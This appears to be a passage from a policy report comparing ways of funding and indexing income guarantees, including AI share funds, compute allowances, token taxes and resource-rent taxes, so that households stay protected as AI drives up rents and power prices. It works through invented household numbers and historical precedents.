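Giving people more control over capital does not better protect them from price shocks. A personal account of AI shares is harder for a government to cut than a basic income, but it loses value in the same way if AI profits fall while rents rise. Bans on selling can make this worse. A tenant could sell unrestricted shares to pay the deposit on a flat, which would protect her from rent increases. If the law makes her keep the shares, as Growiec and colleagues recommend for universal basic capital, she remains exposed to rising rents. A rule that let people exchange their shares for a home, but not for cash, would avoid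 that problem and still prevent most people from spending their capital.

### Which revenue rises with rents and power bills?

Any of these payments could be tied to prices if the government had enough money in the years when prices were high. Revenue from AI companies would rise in those years only if AI had caused the price increase. AI companies may well earn more when booming demand for AI makes electricity scarce, but they earn less when a drought or a war makes it scarce, because their costs rise and their customers have less to spend.

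Strong demand for AI might not enrich the companies that make the models. If several offer similar services, competition could hold down their profits while owners of chips, power stations and well-placed sites collect the gains. Growiec and colleagues expect software to earn almost nothing in the long run. Sanders's fund would do better in that case than a fund started with donated shares in a few AI developers, because it would also own data centres and makers of chips and robots.

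A tax on the use of AI has a similar weakness. Growiec and colleagues discuss a "token tax", which Irwin, Wu and Barez, among others, proposed in 2026. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, so the tax would rise with how much work the model does. Growiec and colleagues think it could reduce inequality at first, since very few people own AI software, but they expect this effect to fade as software becomes abundant and earns a smaller share of income. Companies could also avoid a tax on the price of AI services by understating that price, for instance when one part of a firm sells to another.

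In the 2026 scenario "Plan A", Larsen and colleagues imagine an international limit on the number of robots and AI chips. Governments would auction permits to build them and share the revenue as a "Citizen's Dividend". Growiec and colleagues regard this as equivalent to a tax on chips and robots that funds a basic income, but harder to evade because companies pay before they build. The limit would also protect households directly, since fewer chips use less electricity. But the permits would lose value if electricity became expensive for other reasons. A company that can earn $100 from a chip, and spends $20 on electricity and $30 on everything else, would pay up to $50 for a permit. If the price of electricity doubled and nothing else changed, it would pay up to $30.

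Taxes on the owners of scarce resources don't have this problem, because the owners gain no matter what caused the shortage. Suppose power stations can supply 100 units of electricity at a cost of 8 per unit, and households buy 40 units and businesses buy 60. If the price rises from 10 to 20 and nobody changes how much they buy, households pay 400 more.

| Tax | Revenue before | Revenue after | Increase |
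|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per unit on businesses | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| 10% of businesses' electricity bills | 60 | 120 | 60 |
| 40% of power stations' income above cost | 80 | 480 | 400 |

The last tax raises exactly enough to compensate households. The owners gain 1,000 from the higher price, 400 of it from households, so a tax rate equal to the households' share of purchases recovers the 400. This holds at any price as long as supply is fixed and the owners' costs don't change.

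It also answers part of an objection that Growiec and colleagues take from Trammell and Patel, that natural resources earn less than 5 per cent of income. If income averages $80,000 a person, even a 100 per cent tax on that share would raise at most $4,000 a person each year. That is far too little to replace wages, but it could cover the added cost when resource prices rise, because households cannot lose more from a price rise than resource owners gain. Compensating tenants for higher rents would require taxing urban land, which the 5 per cent figure excludes.

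There are several practical limits:

- A country that imports its gas, as Germany mostly does, can't tax the foreign producers who gain.
- Part of a price rise may cover higher costs, such as fuel for power stations, and provides nothing to tax.
- Taxing the profits of new power stations would discourage companies from building them. A government could exempt new plants for a number of years.
- Equal payments would still leave people in badly insulated homes out of pocket.

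Land is easier to tax in some ways, because its supply is fixed and its owner can't move it abroad. Landlords already charge as much as tenants will pay, so they can't easily pass the tax on. Growiec and colleagues warn that it can be hard to separate the value of a site from the value of the buildings and pipes on it. The government would also have to revalue land often. If it revalued land only every five years, a sudden rise in rents could go untaxed for most of that time. Some homeowners would owe more tax without any extra income, although the government could let them pay when they sell.

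A tax on the electricity that AI uses is simple to collect because meters already record the usage. It also gives companies a reason to use less, which helps hold down the price for everyone else. But if the tax is a fixed amount per unit, revenue doesn't rise with the price of electricity, and it falls if AI becomes more efficient. If households also paid the tax, it would raise the bills that the income payments were supposed to cover.

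General consumption taxes are poorly suited to this problem. They could pay for redistribution while wages are shrinking, according to work by Korinek and Lockwood that Growiec and colleagues cite. But if machines use a growing share of resources for purposes other than human consumption, a consumption tax would make people pay more for their purchases while leaving that competing use untaxed.

### An allowance of computing power

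In a May 2024 interview on the *All-In* podcast, Sam Altman wondered whether "universal basic compute" might replace universal basic income. Everyone would get a share of the computing power behind a future AI model, which they could use, resell or donate. He was speaking informally and did not say how the scheme would be funded, how large it would be or who would run it.

A compute allowance could help people who need AI for education, medical advice or running a business and could not otherwise afford it. It would do less for someone who needs housing. She would have to sell her computing time, so her real consumption would depend on the price she got for it relative to the prices of housing and power.

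Suppose the tenant receives 1,000 hours a month on an AI chip instead of her $2,000 in cash. Each hour rents for $2 and uses 1 kilowatt-hour of electricity, which costs 10 cents. If her rent and electricity bill then double and software gets cheaper, she needs $2,800 a month.

| What happens to computing | Price per hour | Value of her allowance |
|---|---|---|
| The price stays the same | $2.00 | $2,000 |
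| Data centres pass on the higher cost of power | $2.10 | $2,100 |
| Strong demand for AI raises chip rents by 40% | $2.80 | $2,800 |
| Better chips halve the price of computing | $1.00 | $1,000 |

In this example, doubling the price of electricity adds only 5 per cent to the chip's rent, so the allowance is a poor hedge against expensive power unless strong demand for AI is raising the prices of both power and computing. The last row shows the greatest long-term danger. If computing again lost half its value every 18 months, a fixed quantity would be worth about a thousandth of the original amount after 15 years. A fixed share of the world's computing capacity would hold its value much better, because it would grow as companies built more.

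The terms of sale matter as much as the market price. Nobody can store an hour of computing and sell it later, so the tenant has to accept what buyers offer at the time. Millions of people would have small amounts to sell, and only a few companies could combine them into lots that large customers would buy. If the company running the exchange kept 40 per cent, the tenant would get $1,680 in the most favourable row of the table. She would get nothing if the rules banned resale or if the allowance worked only on a model that people no longer wanted.

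She could instead use AI to do paid work. But other people could rent the same chips and offer the same service, so competition would push her earnings towards what the computing time was worth anyway.

A government could avoid most of these difficulties by selling the computing time in bulk and giving people the money. The payment would still rise and fall with the price of computing, but recipients would no longer need to find a buyer. An allowance that people hold themselves is more appealing if the worry is political, because it gives them a direct claim on a productive asset, though that claim is only as secure as the company or government that runs the data centre.

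### When the state owns what it regulates

A government that owns shares in AI companies gains when they do well, so it may regulate them less strictly. Suppose safety officials want to delay a new model, and the delay would reduce the value of AI companies by $1 trillion. A fund that owned half of those companies would lose $500 billion, and its 5 per cent payout would fall by $25 billion a year, or about $74 a person. Recipients could then have a reason to oppose a delay meant to protect them.

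The same conflict would affect decisions about electricity. Suppose a new rule makes data centres pay $20 billion a year for power stations that households would otherwise have funded. If the public fund owns half of the data centres, it loses $10 billion a year in profits. Households still gain $10 billion a year overall, but the fund's officials would see a loss in their accounts, while the benefit would be spread over millions of electricity bills.

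Governments already face a milder form of this conflict because they tax company profits. The US federal rate is 21 per cent, so the government gains financially when the companies it regulates make more profit. A 50 per cent holding on top of that tax would make the conflict much larger. Non-voting shares would limit the state's power over companies but would not change its financial interest in them.

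Sanders told reporters that the public needs "the ability to stand up and say no" to harmful AI developments. Under his proposal, seven commissioners would vote the fund's shares and appoint as many company directors as its stake allowed. The president would choose the commissioners from lists drawn up by the leaders of the Senate and the House, with no more than four from one party, and could remove them only for misconduct or failure to do their job. Commissioners could not own AI shares or have worked for an AI company in the previous two years, and they would have to publish their votes.

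The bill directs the commissioners to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Their directors could pursue these goals even if this lowered the company's profits. This reduces the risk that the state will ignore safety to earn more, but it makes the payments less reliable. For example, a director who stopped a company from replacing its staff might save jobs but lower everyone's dividend. The commissioners could also use their votes to protect people from higher prices by making data centres build their own power supply.

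Some critics object to public ownership itself. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who used to advise the White House on AI, warned that it would bring the state and AI companies closer together and could lead to mass surveillance through a social credit system, according to Bao. Independent commissioners would offer some protection, but a government that wanted such a system could build it more easily if it had directors on every large AI company's board.

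Others think the funds promise too much. In *Silicon Valley Socialism*, Cameron (2026) argues that AI companies are very different from the industries that pay for funds like Norway's and Alaska's. One important difference is that Norway and Alaska invested their oil income around the world, while Sanders's fund would start with AI shares. Because the fund could never be forced to sell those shares to meet its payouts, it might hold little else for decades.

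Zuckerman, writing in the British magazine Prospect, compares the likely size of such a fund with the almost $12 trillion that American workers earned in 2024. Sanders's full $350 billion payout would replace less than 3 per cent of those wages. Zuckerman suspects that companies may offer shares mainly to fend off regulation, "maybe even as a bribe". If that worked, a small donation could save owners money, since giving up 5 per cent of a company costs them less than a rule that would reduce its value by 10 per cent.

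## One price shock applied to every design

Suppose a family that rents its home receives $2,000 a month and spends all of it. AI then makes most products cheaper but competes with people for land and power. All the figures are invented.

| | Monthly cost before | Change in price | Cost of the same things after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | $700 | doubles | $1,400 |
| Energy | $200 | triples | $600 |
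| Food | $300 | rises 30% | $390 |
| Other goods | $800 | fall 40% | $480 |
| Total | $2,000 | | $2,870 |

### How much each design covers

The next table gives the family's position in the first month, assuming that every adjustment arrives at once.

| Design | Payment | What the old basket costs the family | Shortfall | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sum | $2,000 | $2,870 | $870 | 70% |
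| Sum tied to a general price index | $2,140 | $2,870 | $730 | 75% |
| Fixed sum, plus the old price for 80% of past energy use | $2,000 | $2,550 | $550 | 78% |
| Index-linked sum, plus the same energy guarantee | $2,140 | $2,550 | $410 | 84% |
| A home the family owns and cannot sell, plus $1,300 in cash | $1,300 | $1,470 | $170 | 88% |
| Sum tied to the family's own basket | $2,870 | $2,870 | none | 100% |
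| Fund payout that falls by 30% | $1,400 | $2,870 | $1,470 | 49% |
| Fund payout that doubles | $4,000 | $2,870 | none | 139% |

The shortfalls are easier to compare than the percentages, because the energy guarantee and the owned home reduce the bill itself.

The general index gives housing a weight of 20 per cent, energy 5, food 10 and other goods 65. It rises to 0.20 × 2 + 0.05 × 3 + 0.10 × 1.3 + 0.65 × 0.6, or 1.07. Official inflation would be 7 per cent, while this family's costs would rise by 43.5 per cent. The energy guarantee saves the family $320 of the $400 increase in its energy bill but none of the $700 increase in its housing costs.

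Full coverage may be more than the family needs. With $2,870 it could buy everything it bought before, but it could also use less energy and buy more of the cheap goods. If it kept spending the same share of its income on each category, about $2,410 would leave it as well off as before. It would then have 40 per cent less housing, 60 per cent less energy and twice as many other goods. Few families could adjust that much within a year, so the right payment probably starts closer to $2,870 and falls as they adapt.

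A fund payout would have to rise by 43.5 per cent to cover the basket. Whether it rose that much would depend on what the fund owned, and the payout rule could delay any gain. If the fund doubled in value but paid out a percentage of its average value over five years, the family would get $2,400 in the first year, or 84 per cent of what it needed.

### Whose basket should the index follow?

Baskets differ a lot between and within countries. According to the OECD's *Crude awakening* (2026), energy takes about 17 per cent of household budgets in Latvia and 5 per cent in the United Kingdom. If energy prices tripled, the average Latvian household would need 34 per cent more income and the average British one 10 per cent more.

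The ONS, Britain's statistics office, publishes separate price indexes for different kinds of household. In the year to September 2026, costs rose 4.1 per cent for low-income households and 3.7 per cent for high-income ones, while the main consumer price index rose 3.5 per cent. Energy added 0.46 percentage points to inflation for the low-income group and 0.24 for the high-income group. Three months earlier, inflation had been slightly lower for low-income households than for high-income ones. In ordinary times, a separate index would therefore change payments only a little, and not always upwards.

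These indexes also average households differently from most price indexes. Suppose one household spends $9,000 a month, $450 of it on energy, and another spends $1,000, $200 of it on energy. Most price indexes would give energy a weight of 6.5 per cent, its share of their combined spending. Within each group, ONS instead averages the households' own shares, here 5 and 20 per cent, which gives a weight of 12.5 per cent. If energy prices tripled, the usual method would show a rise of 13 per cent and the ONS method 25 per cent. The poorer household would need 40 per cent more, and only an index for households like it would show a rise close to that.

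Tying payments to each family's actual spending would go too far, because a family could raise its future payments by moving to a bigger home. Tying them to the cost of a standard basket for each type of household would avoid this.

### What owning a home adds

The owned home does better than the energy guarantee because it covers the largest cost. An early version of *Owner-Occupied Housing as a Hedge Against Rent Risk* points out that every household needs somewhere to live, so renting is risky too. An owner gets housing at a known cost and faces the risk of a fall in house prices only when she sells. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, losing $100,000 on a sale 20 years from now is equivalent to losing about $38,000 today.

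In the published version, Sinai and Souleles (2005) show that owning is less risky for people who expect to stay longer, or to move somewhere with similar changes in housing costs. A ban on selling would weaken the advantage for people who move, because an owner who moved for work could not sell her home to pay for another, although she could rent it out if the law allowed. They also find that house prices are higher relative to rents where rent risk is greater, so a government that bought homes for people there would already be paying extra for the protection.

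### The four questions, case by case

The household test assumes everyone follows the rules. The next table applies the four questions from the first section to the guarantees governments have tried and to Sanders's proposed fund.

| Case | What was the payment tied to? | Who bore the cost when prices rose? | Who could change the rule? | Could recipients sell or lose the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
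| College grain rents | Wheat and malt prices, for a third of the old rent | Tenant farmers | Parliament | Colleges could not waive it |
| Speenhamland scale | Price of bread | Local taxpayers | Magistrates, parishes, Parliament | Lost it as earnings rose |
| US Social Security | Consumer prices, once payments began | Taxpayers | Congress | Could not sell it |
| Argentina's bonds | Official price index | The state, then bondholders | The government, through the statistics office | Could sell, at a loss |
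| Iran's cash payments | Nothing | Recipients | The government | Kept it if they earned more, but inflation eroded it |
| Germany's price brakes | Contract price and past energy use | The state, mostly | Parliament | Lost it after a year |
| South Africa's free electricity | 50 kWh a month | The state | National and local government | Lost it if unregistered or without a meter |
| Alaska's dividend | Fund income, then a yearly vote | Recipients | Legislature and governor | Lost it on leaving the state |
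| University endowments | Usually the fund's past value | Universities and their staff | Trustees and presidents | No personal claim |
| Norway's fund | 3% of the fund's value | The national budget | Parliament | No personal claim |
| Native American allotments | A plot of land | Nobody, while families used their own land | Congress and federal officials | Could sell once officials lifted the ban |
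| Osage headrights | Oil and gas income | Oil companies | Congress | Osage could not sell, but outsiders could inherit |
| Alaska Native corporation shares | Corporate profits | Recipients | Congress, then shareholders | Could sell only if shareholders voted for it |
| Sanders's proposed fund | Average value of AI shares | Recipients | Congress | Could not sell, and would need a yearly vote |

Grain rents and headrights rose directly with the price of a scarce resource, and both lasted more than a century. In both cases the people who paid usually earned more when the price rose, since farmers sold grain and oil companies sold oil. English parishes and the German state had no income that rose with their payments. Germany ended its scheme after a year, and the cost of English relief helped bring about the reform of 1834.

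### Formulas, payers and third parties

Some guarantees had a bad formula from the start. Iran's payment was not linked to any price, South Africa's allowance did not account for new appliances, and the 1972 American law counted inflation twice. These are the easiest failures to prevent, because officials can find them by testing the formula with a few price changes before anyone depends on it.

Elsewhere the payer saved money by changing the rule or the figures behind it. Argentina falsified its price index, Britain switched to one that rose more slowly, and Alaska's politicians stopped following the dividend formula. Better formulas would not have prevented this. If a legislature halved a payment tied to the cost of the family's own basket, the family would get $1,435, or 50 per cent of what it needed, whereas a fixed sum paid in full would cover 70 per cent.

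Payers can also have good reasons to cut back. The International Energy Agency reports that in 2022 Indonesia replaced broad fuel subsidies with payments to poorer people as pressure on its budget grew.

Third parties took money where they controlled something the guarantee depended on. Guardians handled the Osage's income, and English farmers could pay lower wages when the parish made up the difference. German gas suppliers set the contract prices that determined the relief, and Brunninger and colleagues found that incumbent suppliers raised those prices.

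Many of these cases are famous because something went wrong, so they can't show how often each kind of failure occurs.

### A combined design

The following design, which uses the parts that worked, guarantees 80 per cent of a standard household's housing, energy and food, and ties the rest of the payment to an index of prices for everything the guarantee doesn't cover. Each month, officials multiply the guaranteed quantities by average market prices in the region and pay the family that amount in cash.

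| Part of the payment | Before the shock | First month after |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of standard housing | $560 | $1,120 |
| 80% of standard energy | $160 | $480 |
| 80% of standard food | $240 | $312 |
| The rest, adjusted once a year | $1,040 | $1,040 |
| Total | $2,000 | $2,952 |

The family gets $82 more than it needs, because other goods have become cheaper and the yearly adjustment has not yet happened. At the next adjustment the last part would fall to $958, for a total of $2,870. The law could instead leave it at $1,040 until prices caught up, as Social Security does. Adjusting the guaranteed part every month avoids the long wait for help that a yearly index can cause.

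India's national subsidised food programme is evidence that guaranteeing fixed quantities can protect people from price changes. Gadenne, Norris and colleagues (2024) found in *In-Kind Transfers as Insurance* that when the programme expanded, people ate more and their calorie intake depended less on prices. This protection matters most to poor households. VoxDev's summary of the research reports that a 10 per cent rise in the price of rice made households 1.1 percentage points more likely to fall below a minimum calorie level, and that poor and rural households accounted for the entire effect.

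India provides the food itself, so the guarantee's value rises with local prices without anyone having to measure them. According to IGC's account of the project, indexing cash to local prices would require accurate and frequent data, which can be hard to get. The combined design needs such data, but because it pays cash, a family keeps the full value of any energy it saves. It also uses average prices, so a supplier can't increase a customer's guarantee payment by charging that customer more.

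A standard quantity would be too little for some people. A family with the same income but twice the energy needs would end up about $400 short. Germany's use of past consumption helped such families. An extra allotment for illness or bad insulation could do the same without rewarding people for heating a swimming pool. Families that own their homes outright would not get the housing part.

An independent office would calculate the index, and the law would specify what to use if the office missed a month or lost its independence. Even an independent office can fall behind, as ONS did when it could not update its household weights for 2026 because survey data was processed late. It used the previous year's weights instead.

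Taxes on resource rents would pay for the increase. Suppose the covered families account for a quarter of the country's housing by rental value, and landowners collect the whole rise in rents. The state has to cover 80 per cent of the rise on that quarter, so it needs a 20 per cent tax on the increase in all land rents. If the families use a tenth of the country's electricity, and domestic producers with unchanged costs collect the whole rise in its price, an 8 per cent tax on that gain would cover 80 per cent of the rise in the families' electricity costs.

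The tax must fall on things whose supply is fixed. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) list land, radio spectrum, satellite orbits and some unique datasets as candidates. They warn that some resources only look fixed in the short run, and that taxing those heavily would reduce investment. For example, the known supply of rare earths, which are used in computing hardware, can grow if companies have a reason to search for more.

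A reserve would cover the higher payments until the extra tax revenue arrives. Each family's payment rises by $952 a month, so a year's delay would cost $11,424 per family, or about $114 billion for 10 million families. If the tax raised only half of what the state needed, a reserve of that size would last two years. The money should be in safe short-term bonds, since shares might fall when resource prices rise. The law should release the money automatically, without a yearly vote like Alaska's.

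### When there is not enough to buy

Payments cannot provide energy that does not exist. DW's *How countries are tackling the global energy crisis* (2026) reported that countries began rationing petrol and people queued for fuel when fighting closed the Strait of Hormuz, a major oil shipping route, in 2026. The OECD found that by 20 April the most common responses were fuel tax cuts, subsidies and price controls. Atlantic Council's *The Strait of Hormuz closure forces a choice* warned that such measures could worsen later shortages by weakening the pressure that high prices put on people to use less.

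The combined design leaves the price of each extra unit alone, which helps. But if recipients bid for the same limited supply with more money, prices could still rise steeply, as in the grain example. Higher rents would raise the housing payment, which could push rents up again. The land tax would recover some of the money from landlords but would not create any homes.

New supply can also take years. PJM's July auction secured only 525 megawatts from new power stations and upgrades to existing ones, although forecast peak demand had grown by about 2,000 megawatts since the previous auction (PJM, 2026). Data centres accounted for nearly 5,100 of the 5,250 megawatts added to the forecast in that earlier auction (PJM, 2025). Requiring data centres to cut their use first during a shortage would therefore help households more than raising everyone's payments.

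If supply still fell below the guaranteed quantities, the state would have to ration. Suppose 100 families are each guaranteed 160 units of energy, but only 12,000 are available. Equal rations would give each family 120 units. Song analyses a version of rationing where people receive points they can't sell, and each person's share of the good equals their share of the points. Equal points give everyone equal access, but they produce the greatest total benefit only if everyone values the good equally. A family in a warm flat couldn't pass its unused points to one in a cold house. Letting people sell their rations would solve that problem, but the poorest might sell energy they needed.

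### Migration

A generous guarantee would attract people from places without one. If the population grew by 10 per cent, a fund with a fixed amount to pay out would have to cut each payment by about 9 per cent, while the combined design would cost 10 per cent more. If wages had collapsed, the newcomers would pay little tax on their earnings. But their need for homes would raise rents, and the land tax would recover part of that rise.

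A waiting period like Alaska's would slow this down but leave new arrivals unprotected. A closed list like the Osage roll would eventually exclude even members' descendants.

Regional price differences cause similar problems within a country. Suppose rents double on average but triple in the family's city. A housing payment based on the national average would leave the family about $620 short. One based on local rents would reduce the gap to about $60, but it would also encourage people to move to the most expensive cities, where homes are already scarce.

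### An eroding tax base

The resource taxes would fund only the increase in payments. Ordinary taxes would still have to fund the original $2,000 a month, or $24,000 a year. Ieong, Saputra and colleagues note in *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base* that most rich countries tax labour income significantly more heavily than capital income. If $100 moved from wages taxed at 35 per cent to profits taxed at 20 per cent, the state would lose $15 in tax even though total income had not changed.

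Korinek and Lockwood would rely on consumption taxes at first, then tax AI systems' capital directly if those systems came to absorb most resources. They compare taxing this capital to harvesting from a growing tree, since taking more now leaves less to grow. In their simplest model, the best yearly tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4 per cent. When people are less willing to postpone consumption and capital grows by 20 per cent a year before tax, the best rate is about 11 per cent.

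If the AI systems start with capital of 100, a 4 per cent tax raises 4.8 in the first year and an 11 per cent tax raises 13.2. Capital then grows by 15 per cent a year under the lower tax and by 7 per cent under the higher one. The lower tax brings in more each year only after about 14 years, which is too long for families who depend on the payments to cover their rent.

A country whose AI services come from abroad might not be able to tax the capital at all. In the model of Growiec and colleagues, the country's people are equally well off whether foreigners or autonomous AI systems keep the income. Growiec and colleagues mention a proposal by Garman to base companies' contributions to a public capital fund on their sales in each country, which would give companies less reason to move abroad. A foreign company that sold to local customers would have to contribute, but machines that traded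 only with one another would not.

### Repeal

A legislature could still repeal the guarantee. Putting it in the constitution would make repeal harder, but it would also make mistakes such as counting inflation twice harder to fix. A constitution could instead protect the right to a minimum basket, the independence of the statistics office and the reserve, and leave the quantities and tax rates to ordinary law. Politicians could still weaken the guarantee by choosing a smaller basket.

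Owning a home would limit the damage. If the payments stopped, a tenant family would lose everything, while a family that owned its home would still have housing worth $1,400 a month, nearly half the cost of the basket. It would keep that housing only while it could pay for repairs and taxes and the courts still enforced its title.
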